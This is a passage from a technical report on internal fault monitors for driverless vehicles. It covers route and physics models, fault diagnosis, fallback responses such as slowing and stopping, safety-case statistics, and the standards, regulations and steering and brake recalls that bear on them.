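| **Route model alarm** | A healthy vehicle doing something new | Unfamiliar driving and an abnormal response, such as a skid during an evasive move |

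This table is reasoning from what each model describes. None of the iCab or physics-model experiments tested the combination.

In a U-turn like iCab's, the route model raises an alarm because the training laps contained no U-turns. A vehicle with a 2-metre wheelbase, moving at 1 m/s with its wheels at 30 degrees, should turn at 16.5 degrees per second. If the gyroscope measures about that rate, the physics model raises no alarm and the vehicle is probably healthy. The U-turn may still be unsafe, however, and forged steering commands from an attacker produce the same pattern if the vehicle carries them out correctly.

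A weakening motor should produce the opposite pattern. Suppose the motor of the 600 kg example vehicle delivers only 80% of the force its controller commands. Accelerating at 0.5 m/s² takes 388 newtons, so the controller must command 485. Speed and power at the wheels stay normal, so the route model raises no alarm, but the physics model detects that the vehicle accelerates too little for the commanded force. Once the motor can no longer hold the vehicle's usual speed on a slope, both models raise an alarm.

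An overloaded vehicle is harder to place in the table because it can fall into either cell of the right-hand column. With four passengers on board, the same acceleration takes 582 newtons, which at 2 m/s is about 1,160 watts instead of 780. A physics model with a fixed mass raises an alarm. A route model trained on steering and velocity does not, because the controller maintains the speed. If the route model also uses power, it probably raises an alarm too, unless the vehicle carried passengers on some of the training laps. Readers therefore need to know which signals each model uses.

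A fault may be present even when neither model raises an alarm. *UAV-SEAD* notes that robust control can keep a faulty system running for a while. If the motor has lost 3% of its force, the controller requests 400 newtons instead of 388, a difference that ordinary noise would hide.

Another approach is to give a single monitor the current manoeuvre as an input. *Unsupervised Maneuver-Aware Acoustic Fault Detection for Autonomous Drones* (2026) gives a network the drone's flight direction along with its sound, so ordinary differences between flying left and flying forward affect the score less. This approach requires normal recordings of every manoeuvre, which iCab did not have for the U-turn.

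### Tracing a fault to a component

A fault in a motor or a brake changes what a command achieves. Niggemann (2026), in *LaplaceDiag*, uses this to narrow down the faulty part. A neural network trained on healthy recordings splits its prediction in two:

$$\hat{Y} = b(h) + G\,U$$

Here $b(h)$ is what the sensors would show if past operation continued, $U$ contains the commands to the actuators (motors, pumps or valves), and $G$ is a matrix of how strongly each command affects each sensor. During operation, the software keeps $b$ fixed, re-estimates $G$ from recent data and compares it with the healthy version. It divides each change by its uncertainty and flags an actuator if the result is unusually large compared with healthy recordings.

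Niggemann did not test this on vehicles, but the example vehicle shows how it could help. The table assumes separate friction brakes and flat ground:

| Condition | Acceleration per 100 N of motor command | Deceleration per 100 N of brake command | Constant deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy and empty | 0.167 m/s² | 0.167 m/s² | 0.147 m/s² |
| Motor at 80% | 0.133 m/s² | 0.167 m/s² | 0.147 m/s² |
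| Four passengers | 0.111 m/s² | 0.111 m/s² | 0.147 m/s² |
| Brake dragging with 130 N | 0.167 m/s² | 0.167 m/s² | 0.363 m/s² |

The weak motor changes only the effect of the motor command, while the passengers change the effects of both commands. The dragging brake adds a constant without changing either effect. A 5% slope would also add a constant, so the vehicle needs a tilt sensor to distinguish a slope from a dragging brake.

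Niggemann first tested the method on a simulated plant with two pumps, one of which lost 40% or 60% of its effectiveness. Twenty minutes after the fault began, the method singled out the correct pump in 113 of 120 recordings. A standard forecasting network predicted healthy operation more accurately, but a diagnosis based on it singled out the correct pump in only 57 recordings and was ambiguous in the other 63.

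If two commands always change together, the method cannot separate their effects and is meant to return "not determined". This could easily happen on iCab's route, since power rises whenever the wheels turn in the simplified lap. A short test drive that varied steering and power independently would help separate their effects.

Feedback control can also make the cause of a fault harder to identify. In a simulated chemical process, the method found the affected actuator in 248 of 249 evaluations of a loss of feed pressure. That actuator was a valve whose controller was compensating for the loss, so the method located the right pipe but not the cause. A vehicle's speed controller compensates for faults too, so a dragging brake might lead a mechanic to replace a sound motor.

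### From a faulty part to what the vehicle can still do

Knowing which part has failed is not enough to determine which manoeuvres remain safe. In *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Schubert, Kaufmann and colleagues estimate this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probable state of each item depends on the items below it. The bottom items are components, including four wheel motors, the brakes and the software that estimates position. The capabilities "accelerate", "decelerate" and "estimate motion" are above them, and the ability to carry out a particular manoeuvre is at the top.

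Each item can be good, probably good, probably bad or bad. Experts wrote a rule for every combination of inputs, and software turned the rules into probabilities. A single score then summarises the four probabilities $B_1$ to $B_4$:

$$b = 0.5 + \frac{B_1 + 0.33\,B_2 - 0.33\,B_3 - B_4}{2}$$

Schubert and colleagues tested the network on recordings from a real vehicle and simulated the failures by altering the data. The score for "accelerate" fell from 90% to 63% when one motor failed and to 37% when two failed. The score for following a set speed was 54% with one failed motor and below 34% with two. A poor position estimate lowered these scores to as low as 34% and 27%. The score for stopping stayed much higher, because stopping does not require acceleration. Schubert and colleagues suggest ruling out manoeuvres that score below 50%, which would leave only the stop.

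The scores express expert judgement, not measured success rates. The rules cover one scenario, a straight one-way street at 50 km/h, and extending them to many scenarios would take an impractical number of new rules. The network also has to receive the motor failure as an error signal, because it works out the consequences of a known fault and does not find the fault itself.

All this takes time. *SDVDiag* (2026), which traces faults in a vehicle's software services, waits until a score has stayed high for five seconds and, by default, asks an operator to confirm before it ranks the likely causes. A car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres in those five seconds. Niggemann's first check of the pumps came seven minutes after the fault began. The vehicle's first response therefore has to be safe for several possible causes.

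### Adding new behaviour to the model

If the cause turns out to be a harmless new manoeuvre, the route model should learn it, or the same alarm will return on every drive. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues designed their 2020 method to learn in stages:

1. Start with a very simple model, which for positions is the starting filter that predicts no change.
2. Store the samples that no existing model predicts well.
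3. Group these samples into new clusters, giving differences in velocity more weight than differences in position, and calculate new transition tables.
4. Add the result to the set of models. On later drives, run all of them in parallel and use the one with the smallest error.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues first trained networks on video of straight driving only, and these flagged every corner as abnormal. They then trained further networks on the stored corner images, after which the whole training lap scored as normal. The experiment used the U-turn and the emergency stop only to test detection and did not include steering or motor power signals.

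The same procedure can learn a fault as normal. It selects samples that the existing models predict badly, and a worn steering motor can produce such samples just as a new manoeuvre can. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe no step in which a person checks the cause. The software always uses the model with the smallest error, so adding a model can only lower that error or leave it unchanged. If the alarm level stays the same, an update can therefore make the monitor less sensitive but never more sensitive.

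*Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends suspending anomaly decisions when operating conditions change, and retraining on data from the new normal conditions. This suits a known change, such as new tyres. The paper also suggests scheduling the retraining when such changes are monitored directly. Retraining is risky when the change is only inferred from the signals, because the change may itself be a fault, and the monitor would then raise no alarms while it was being retrained to treat that fault as normal.

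As a first filter based on the two-by-two table, the software could store a stretch of driving for learning only if the physics model raised no alarm. This would still let through forged commands and faults too small for the physics model to detect, so a person should approve each update. An engineer with access to the recordings and the maintenance records is better placed to do this than the vehicle's software or an operator who wants fewer alarms. Before releasing the update, the engineer can run it on recordings of known faults to check that it still detects them.

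The manufacturer is probably responsible for this. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The regulation requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and to monitor their vehicles continuously in service, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

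### Logging and slowing down

The mildest response is to record the event and drive on. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture that automatically starts recording when a monitor flags a problem, so that engineers can use the data for retraining. Its monitors check how the vehicle perceives its surroundings, not its steering or motor. Recording may be enough for a brief route alarm at low speed if the physics model doesn't also raise an alarm.

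Slowing down gives the vehicle more time and reduces the harm in a crash, since going from 50 to 30 km/h removes 64% of the kinetic energy. Harder, Kulkarni and Behl (2025) built this response into the safety software of a full-size autonomous racing car, described in *HALO*. The car normally uses a position estimate that combines several sensors and updates 100 times a second. If the variance of that estimate exceeds 0.1225 m² (a standard deviation of 35 cm), the software switches to plain satellite positions, which update 20 times a second, and the car slows down. On the track, the variance once rose to 0.12385 while that of the satellite position was 0.000069, and the switch worked as intended.

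HALO covers three types of fault: a program that crashes or stalls, data that arrive late or are inaccurate, and unsafe decisions based on good data. Four monitoring programs handle them. Several of the limits are times without data, after which the car stops:

| Missing data | Time limit | Distance at 40 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite position | 0.5 s | 20 m |
| Signal from the team's base station | 10 s | 400 m |
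| Race-flag messages | 25 s | 1,000 m |

The limits are long for data the car can briefly do without. For example, parts of a track have poor radio coverage, and a shorter limit would stop the car there on every lap.

HALO checks steering, throttle and brake commands against permitted ranges. But Harder and colleagues list no safety monitor for the incoming wheel speeds or engine data, so a monitor of internal signals would fill a gap in this design.

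### Reconfiguring control

Some faults leave enough working parts for the vehicle to continue. In one recorded run, HALO's program for choosing the position source crashed. Another program waited 500 milliseconds for a signal that it was still running, then took over its task. The car stopped only after the positioning software also crashed.

Weak actuators need a different solution. Reuter and colleagues simulated a research vehicle whose four wheels steer, drive and brake independently. When one actuator weakens, the controller adjusts how it uses all the actuators. A neural network then predicts how far the vehicle would stray sideways from its planned path, so the planner can reject manoeuvres that have become unsafe.

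The network learned from 33,300 simulated runs, which combined 222 road segments, 15 manoeuvres and 10 actuator conditions. Conformal prediction adjusts the network's output so that the true deviation falls within the predicted range at least 90% of the time. With a single adjustment for all roads, the range contained the true deviation in 94.3% of cases on straighter roads but only 84.8% on more curved ones. Adjusting the two groups separately brought both figures to about 91%.

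In their example, a parked vehicle blocks the lane and the car approaches at 50 km/h. It can change lanes gently or sharply, or stop. With heavy degradation, the front right wheel keeps only 15% of its steering range and 2% of its steering speed. The table gives the largest sideways deviation in metres:

| Sideways acceleration | 2.5 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
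| Healthy, predicted limit | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Light degradation, predicted limit | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Heavy degradation, predicted limit | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Heavy degradation, simulated result | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.68 |

The planner rejects any manoeuvre with a predicted limit of 0.675 metres or more. Light degradation therefore rules out none of the five manoeuvres, and heavy degradation rules out only the sharpest lane change. If the planner rejected all five, the car would stop in its lane.

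The prediction depends on diagnosis, because the network must be given the steering range, steering speed and torque that each wheel has left. Reuter and colleagues warn that the prediction is not valid for conditions unlike the simulated ones, and that moving pedestrians would change the problem drastically. They have not yet validated it on a real vehicle.

### Handing over and stopping

If the vehicle cannot resolve a problem itself, Aslam and colleagues' architecture alerts a remote operator, who takes over responsibility for safety. The operator can change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive the vehicle remotely or send someone to it. The vehicle regains control only when the operator confirms that the problem is over.

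Handing control to a remote operator helps most when the software cannot interpret a scene that a person can. It helps less with a steering fault, because the operator has to use the same weak steering motor, with a radio delay added. The vehicle also has to stay safe until the operator responds. If the response takes ten seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 139 metres in that time.

Stopping is the most severe response, and it also depends on which components still work. Harder and colleagues prefer a gradual stop, because locking the brakes at racing speed can make the car spin. Normally, the monitor signals the speed controller to reduce the target speed to zero. If the speed controller has crashed, the monitor sends a moderate brake command itself. If the program that passes commands to the hardware has also crashed, the only option is to shut off the engine. After a gradual stop, the car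 stays stationary until five seconds have passed without a new request to stop.

Harder and colleagues accept that the car will sometimes stop when it could have continued safely. For example, a car alone on the track can race without flag messages, but the team would then have one less way to stop it in an emergency.

### A needless stop or a missed fault

A needless stop on a public road wastes driving time and can also block other drivers and emergency responders. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas introduced stricter rules after robotaxis blocked first responders. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a driver who waited 50 minutes behind two robotaxis at an intersection before calling the police. Neither case necessarily started with an anomaly alarm, but a monitor that stops the vehicle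 too readily would have the same effect.

The choice depends on the probability $p$ that the alarm indicates a dangerous fault. If driving on with such a fault costs $M$ on average and a stop costs $S$, stopping is better than driving on when

$$p\,M > S$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that $M$ is \$100,000, a stop on a quiet street costs \$100 and a stop in a busy junction costs \$2,000. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h costs \$10 and reduces the expected harm in proportion to the kinetic energy. The expected costs are then:

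| Probability of a dangerous fault | Drive on | Slow down | Stop on a quiet street | Stop in a junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | \$100 | \$46 | \$100 | \$2,000 |
| 5% | \$5,000 | \$1,810 | \$100 | \$2,000 |
| 50% | \$50,000 | \$18,010 | \$100 | \$2,000 |

A monitor with one false alarm a day and one correct alarm every three years would be close to the first row. On these figures, its alarms justify slowing down but not stopping. If a physics alarm at the same moment raises the probability to 5%, the vehicle should stop at once on a quiet street. In a junction, it should drive slowly to the other side and stop there, if its steering still works well enough. At 50%, it should stop even in the junction.

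## The safety case for an internal monitor

Before a monitor may stop a vehicle on a public road, the developer has to show that the monitor makes the vehicle safer. Developers of autonomous vehicles increasingly do this with a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment.

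A safety case divides one broad claim into narrower ones until a test, calculation or inspection can support each one. The argument is the reasoning that connects this evidence to the claim. For example, a record of 30 detected brake faults is evidence, and the argument must include the reasons why those 30 resemble the faults that will occur on the road.

Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, published its safety case framework in 2021. The framework's main claims are that the vehicle is proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. A monitor of steering and drive signals would mainly support the fail-safe claim.

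### The claims and their weak points

Suppose a developer wants to run a shuttle on one campus route. The top claim could be that the shuttle remains acceptably safe on this route, at up to 30 km/h, when its steering motor, drive motor or brakes fail. The claim names the place, the speed and the faults because evidence gathered under other conditions might not apply. It leaves out pedestrians whom the cameras miss because an internal monitor cannot detect them, so another part of the vehicle's safety case has to cover that danger.

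The top claim depends on five sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | An assessor's likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects the stated faults | Trials with deliberate faults at many severities, speeds and loads | Real faults may be subtler than the deliberate ones |
| It detects them in time | The slowest delays, added to the stopping time | The test may have left out the slowest kind of fault |
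| False alarms are tolerable | Many hours of new normal driving | The weather was good and the shuttle was empty |
| The monitor does not fail together with the part it watches | Wiring diagrams, an analysis of shared parts, and tests that cut the power or freeze the clock | The two may share a weakness that nobody has thought of |
| The response is safe | Tests of slowing and stopping with each fault present | The response may need the part that has failed |

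Small weaknesses in several sub-claims add up. If the monitor detects 99% of dangerous faults and raises the alarm in time for 95% of those, and the response then works 98% of the time, the vehicle handles only about 92% of dangerous faults.

The time limit depends on the fault and the road. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, uses the term "fault-tolerant time interval" for the shortest time between a fault and a hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Detection and response together must fit within it. The car in the earlier example, which a steering fault has turned 2 degrees away from its lane direction, reaches the edge of the lane after 19 metres, or 1.4 seconds at 50 km/h. If the monitor takes 0.6 seconds to detect the fault, about the average for wheel faults on the Khepera robot, and the car then brakes at 4 m/s², it travels 32 metres before it stops.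 Even at 8 m/s² it travels 20 metres, which is still past the edge of the lane.

The sub-claim about timing therefore fails at 50 km/h unless the car has a second way to steer, no matter how many faults the monitor detects. At 30 km/h, the car stops within 14 metres when braking at 4 m/s², so a shuttle at that speed with the same clearance would stay in its lane.

False alarms affect safety as well as convenience. If a dangerous fault occurs once in 100,000 hours and the monitor handles nine in ten, it prevents 0.9 dangerous events per 100,000 hours. If the monitor also stops the vehicle needlessly once a day, and one needless stop in 10,000 leads to a collision, those stops cause 0.4 collisions over the same period. At one needless stop an hour, they cause ten collisions. The 1 in 10,000 rate is invented, but the example shows why an assessor would want to know the effect of the alarms as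 well as their number.

### How many faults the monitor may miss

If dangerous actuator faults occur at a rate $\lambda$ per hour and the monitor misses a share $m$ of them, the rate of undetected faults is

$$\lambda_u = \lambda\,m$$

If a fault occurs once every 100,000 hours and the monitor misses one in ten, one fault goes undetected every million hours. Reducing this to one every 100 million hours requires a monitor that misses only one fault in 1,000. One per 100 million hours is also the limit that ISO 26262 sets for random hardware failures at ASIL D, its strictest safety level.

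To support a miss rate of at most $m$ with 95% confidence, a developer can run $n$ independent fault trials without a single miss, where

$$(1-m)^n \le 0.05$$

For a miss rate of one in 1,000, $n$ is 2,995. If the monitor misses a fault during the test, the developer needs more trials, and the number that may be missed has to be fixed in advance:

| Miss rate to support | Trials with no miss | Trials with one miss | Trials with two misses |
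|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

A monitor that only just meets the target, with a true miss rate of one in 1,000, has a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires 2,995 trials without a miss. A monitor would need a true miss rate of about one in 28,000 to have a 90% chance of passing.

A fleet of 1,000 shuttles, each running ten hours a day, would have about 37 dangerous faults a year and would need 82 years to collect 2,995. Causing the faults deliberately would take 250 hours, at five minutes per trial. But the trials have to be independent, and 3,000 repeats of the same brake fault on the same corner would mostly test one case. The developer has to vary the component, the size and onset of the fault, the speed, the load and the slope, in roughly the proportions that occur in service.

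Those proportions can matter more than the number of trials. Suppose nine out of ten dangerous faults are sudden and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of them, while the rest develop slowly and it misses half. The overall miss rate is then 5%, fifty times the target, but a test with only sudden faults would probably show no misses.

The published detection rates are far from one miss in 1,000. The table applies each of them to a vehicle with one dangerous fault in 100,000 hours:

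| Result | Miss rate | Hours per undetected fault |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.1% | 100 million |
| Khepera robot (Guo and colleagues) | 0.97% of abnormal moments | 10 million |
| Electric car on a test bench (Abboush and colleagues) | 4.3% | 2.3 million |
| Typical residual detectors on legged robots | 25–65% | 150,000–400,000 |
| iCab, steering with power | 0 of 5 events, so up to 45% | 220,000 or more |

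These comparisons are rough. The Khepera figure is a share of moments, and a monitor can miss 1% of moments yet still catch every fault, a little late. Guo and colleagues list 16 detection delays. Even if these came from 16 independent faults with no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as 17%. The iCab events were correct driving manoeuvres, so they provide no direct evidence about faults. The monitors may be good, but the studies ran too few trials to support a claim this strong.

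A developer can also aim for a lower fault rate or add a second mechanism. If the steering motor fails dangerously once in a million hours, a miss rate of one in 100 is enough, and the test takes 299 trials. With a second mechanism, a monitor that misses one fault in ten can work alongside a separate one that misses one in 100. Testing each to its own level takes 328 trials in total. If their misses are independent, which these trials don't show, both miss the same fault once in 1,000 faults.

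### When the monitor fails together with the vehicle

If one fault in 200 defeats both mechanisms, the combined miss rate is 0.6% instead of 0.1%, and one fault goes undetected every 17 million hours. A few hundred trials of each mechanism could easily miss such a shared weakness. ISO 26262 therefore requires an analysis of dependent failures, which are failures that share a cause or lead to one another.

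A monitor can miss a sensor fault if it shares that sensor with the controller. Suppose the steering sensor has slipped by 2 degrees, and both read it. The controller turns the wheels until the reading matches the command, so the monitor sees no discrepancy. A separate gyroscope provides an independent check. For a car with a 3-metre wheelbase travelling at 2 m/s, the 2-degree error corresponds to a yaw rate difference of 1.3 degrees per second. With a typical error of 0.5 degrees per second, the chi-square value is 7.1, which exceeds the 5% limit but not the stricter 0.5% limit. At higher speeds the difference is larger and easier to detect.

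A failure in a shared power supply can shut down both the controller and the monitor. To guard against this, the monitor usually sends a regular signal to a separately powered device, which stops the vehicle if the signal ceases. If a shared clock freezes, an old steering reading can still look current to both programs. A shared processor can delay the monitor just when the controller is busiest. Four iCab models running one after another used 91% of the available time, so they would fall behind if other software took a tenth of the processor's capacity.

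Faults that the controller and monitor share through their training data are harder to remove by using separate hardware. If both were trained on the same laps, and the vehicle took a blind corner too fast on every lap, the controller will repeat the mistake and the monitor will treat it as normal. A physics model does not help, because the vehicle responds as commanded.

The monitor can also break long before it is needed. If its software fails unnoticed once in 10,000 hours and the vehicle tests it at the start of each ten-hour day, each failure lasts five hours on average. The monitor is then out of action 0.05% of the time, which is half the permitted miss rate. If a mechanic tests it only once every 300 hours, it is out of action 1.5% of the time, or 15 times the permitted miss rate. A useful daily test feeds the monitor a recorded fault and checks that the alarm reaches the program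 that would stop the vehicle.

### Protection or field evidence

A developer has to decide whether the safety case relies on the monitor to reduce the risk from faults. If it does, the monitor is a credited safety mechanism. If the monitor provides only field evidence, the vehicle must be acceptably safe without it, and engineers use its records to check their assumptions.

The monitor arguably deserves credit in the safety case because it covers faults for which the vehicle may have no other defence. A motor at 80% of its strength or a dragging brake may not trigger any built-in error code, and a driverless vehicle has nobody on board to notice. The monitor can use a physics model to check the response to every command. A developer could claim a modest detection rate, such as nine faults in ten, after 29 varied trials.

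If the safety case takes credit for the monitor, however, the monitor's hardware and software must meet safety requirements of their own, and every update can undermine the evidence. Engineers who retrain a route model each month to include new manoeuvres can hardly repeat 2,995 trials each time. Misses from a learned model are also not random in the way hardware failures are. A model that learned a dragging brake as normal will miss that fault on every drive, so an average miss rate is a poor guide to the monitor's performance on that vehicle.

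The same monitor can be far less accurate when it is used to collect field evidence than when it is credited as a safety mechanism, because a credited mechanism's miss rate determines how much danger remains. For example, a safety case might assume at most one dangerous steering fault in 100,000 hours. A fleet can support this at 95% confidence with 300,000 hours without a fault, which 100 shuttles running ten hours a day complete in 300 days. If the monitor misses one fault in ten, the fleet needs only about 11% more driving.

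The drawback of field evidence is that it protects future passengers more than present ones. A compromise is to let an uncredited monitor, one the safety case does not rely on, slow the vehicle, provided the safety case shows that the slowing does no harm. This could prevent some accidents.

On current evidence, a safety case can give physics models modest credit at most, and only for actuator faults that the developer has defined and tested on the actual vehicle. Route models are better suited to field evidence because they raise alarms during healthy manoeuvres, need frequent updates and have hardly any published tests with real faults.

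### Standards for faults, unknown hazards and machine learning

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. The current edition dates from December 2018, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) marks it for revision on its page for *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018). The replacement is still a draft. ISO (2026) moved Part 8, on supporting processes, to the ballot stage in October 2026, and DIN's *Road vehicles* project page lists a draft of Part 2, on safety management. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (January 2024), UL Solutions predicted an official release in 2027.

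The standard measures a safety mechanism by its diagnostic coverage, which is the share of a component's failure rate that the mechanism detects or controls. It sorts coverage into low (60%), medium (90%) and high (99%). The miss rate of one in 1,000 would require 99.9% coverage, more than the 99% that the highest class represents. If a dangerous fault occurs once in 100,000 hours, 99% coverage leaves one undetected fault per 10 million hours, ten times the rate that ASIL D allows. A developer would normally need a more reliable actuator or a backup rather than just a better monitor.

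ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise without any fault, for example when a camera performs poorly in low sun. It divides situations into known and unknown, and into hazardous and harmless. The developer has to reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones. An internal monitor can help with the search, because an alarm that only the route model raises may mark a situation the developer never considered. If such alarms become rarer over several months, fewer unknown situations may remain, or engineers may just have added the new drives to the model.

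The monitor has blind spots of the kind ISO 21448 addresses, where a system works as designed but the design is insufficient. For example, it gives a low score to a steady right turn that it has never learned. A developer would have to list this as a known weakness and either correct it or show that another mechanism covers it.

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification that covers machine learning. It requires developers to set safety requirements for each learned component, control the data used to train and test it, and show how the test results support the requirements. For a route model, the developer would have to record which loads, slopes and weather the training laps included, and justify the claim that the laps contained no faults. A physics model with a handful of fitted coefficients needs a shorter argument, but if it also used a neural network to model the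 remaining error, the developer would have to make both arguments.

*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for vehicles at automation levels 3 to 5. At level 3, the car drives itself but a person must take over on request. At level 4, it needs no human driver within its intended conditions, and at level 5 it can drive itself anywhere. The paper recommends also using UL 4600 and ISO 5083. ISO 5083 gives guidance on demonstrating safety, and BSI, the British standards body, lists its scope as design, testing and monitoring after release for levels 3 and 4.

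UL 4600 provides criteria for judging a whole safety case but, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, does not prescribe what the case must look like. The latest edition in GlobalSpec's catalogue of standards is the third, from March 2023. The standard describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", so a developer cannot assume that completing its lists is enough.

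UL 4600 also uses safety performance indicators, and UL Solutions notes that the third edition defines one preferred form more precisely. An indicator combines a measurement with a limit to test whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For the shuttle, one indicator could be the steering motor's time constant, with a limit of 0.3 seconds. If the time constant rises from 0.2 to 0.31 seconds across the fleet, the claim that the shuttle steers promptly needs attention, even if no vehicle has raised an alarm.

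Most work on such indicators concerns traffic. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The AUC for separating crashes from normal driving was 0.883 for the distance to the vehicle ahead and 0.832 for the time to collision. An indicator based on steering and drive residuals would need a similar test against later failures.

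### The UN regulation and national rules

In June 2026, countries voted at the UN on identical new rules for automated driving under two treaties, but the vote alone did not bring the rules into force. On 30 July 2026, the UN notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of draft Regulation No. 185 (United Nations, 2026). The regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object by the end of January 2027. CTV News puts the number of parties at 62, so blocking the regulation would take 13 objections. More than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour, so rejection seems unlikely.

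The United States, Canada and China belong to the 1998 agreement instead, under which the rules are Global Technical Regulation No. 26. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each country should start the process of adopting all or part of the text but can decline if it gives written reasons.

The UN rules for driverless vehicles require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, test credibly, give structured evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, monitor it in service, and equip it to store driving data, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). The law firm Sidley stresses in its analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), that the text relies on the safety case instead of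 a single performance figure. A developer who aims for one undetected fault per 100 million hours must therefore justify that number.

The January 2026 draft required a vehicle to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, objected that nobody has defined how to measure this. Later draft guidance, available on GlobalAutoRegs, lets manufacturers choose their own method and explain it. The human comparison is useful for internal faults because a careful driver notices a dragging brake or a pull in the steering, while a driverless vehicle without an internal monitor may have no way to detect either.

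The Alliance also complained that the draft did not specify whether an independent reviewer must come from outside the company, what qualifications reviewers need, or who is responsible if they approve a case that later proves wrong. It argued that no jurisdiction can yet assess safety cases in the depth the draft calls for. Carmakers have an interest in lighter review, but a shortage of assessors would still be a problem for a monitor whose safety case depends on statistics, machine learning and wiring. Even after the vote, the United Kingdom found requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no specific assessment provision in the text, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

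The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets rules for fully automated vehicles on predefined routes and in predefined areas, so a campus shuttle approved for sale in the European Union could fall under it. The original text, since amended, requires the driving system to diagnose its own faults and assess whether it can still drive. If it cannot, it must stop the vehicle in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². If the fault affects steering or braking, the stop must allow for the remaining performance. The vehicle may move again only after a self-check or an operator confirms that the cause has gone.

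An internal monitor could provide evidence that a manufacturer meets several of these duties, including the separate requirement to manage wear over the vehicle's life. But the regulation sets an outcome without requiring this method, so a manufacturer could instead meet it with duplicate sensors and ordinary limits on each signal.

China has gone further towards binding dates with its standard GB 44721:2026, which, according to GlobalAutoRegs, applies to new vehicle types at levels 3 and 4 from July 2027 and to all such types a year later. In the United States, NHTSA plans to replace voluntary guidance from 2017 chapter by chapter, as announced in *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. Safety cases are one possible chapter, and the comment period runs until July 2027.

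### Steering, drive and brake recalls

Recalls show that some faults in cars on the road involve the signals that an internal monitor uses. In February 2025, Tesla recalled 2023 Model 3 and Model Y cars because the circuit board for the power steering could become overstressed. Fortune (2025) reported that the driver could lose power assistance when the car stopped and then set off again. The driver could still steer, but with much more effort. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

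NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V092* (2026) reports 376,241 affected cars. Tesla had identified 3,012 warranty claims that might be related, according to CBT News. If each car had driven an hour a day for 18 months, that would be about one claim per 70,000 hours of driving, close to the fault rate used in the calculations above. Many of the claims probably involved no danger, and some may have had other causes.

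In a driverless car that steers with the assistance motor, the same failure could leave the software unable to turn the wheels. A physics monitor would detect this quickly. Suppose the car has a 3-metre wheelbase and pulls away at 1 m/s² while the software commands a front-wheel angle of 10 degrees, but the wheels stay straight. After half a second, the car has moved only 13 centimetres, but the predicted yaw rate is 1.7 degrees per second and the measured one is zero. If the typical error is 0.5 degrees per second, the chi-square value is 11, which is enough for an alarm.

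However, the car already displayed a warning for this fault, according to the recall notice in Destination Charged's *Tesla Model Y, Model 3 recall (2025034)* (2026). The monitor would have added a second, independent detection and perhaps little else. The signals might have given an early warning, but nothing in the published descriptions suggests that steering became slower or weaker before the board failed.

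Fleet records might have been more useful. EVMagz reports that Tesla issued the software fix in October (apparently 2023, judging by its version number, 2023.38.4) but filed the recall much later. By 23 January 2025, 99% of the affected US cars had installed the fix. A regulator with access to steering residuals from the whole fleet could have compared the failure rate before and after the update, without waiting for warranty claims.

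Recordings would also help with intermittent faults. NHTSA's *Intermittent Loss of Electric Power Steering* (2025), an investigation opened in September, lists 94 complaints. A mechanic often cannot reproduce such a fault, but a monitor could store the command, the wheel angle and the yaw rate from the moment it occurred.

A recall of Volvo hybrids and electric cars shows the limits of detection. NHTSA warned that cars from model years 2020 to 2026 could lose all braking while going downhill, and that this had already caused one serious incident. On a 10% slope, a car whose software commands 3 m/s² of braking would instead speed up by about 0.8 m/s². A monitor would easily detect this difference of 3.8 m/s², but its alarm would not slow the car, which would go from 50 km/h to about 65 km/h within five seconds. The safety case would need a separate brake that the faulty software cannot disable,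 and a test showing that this brake can stop the car on that slope.

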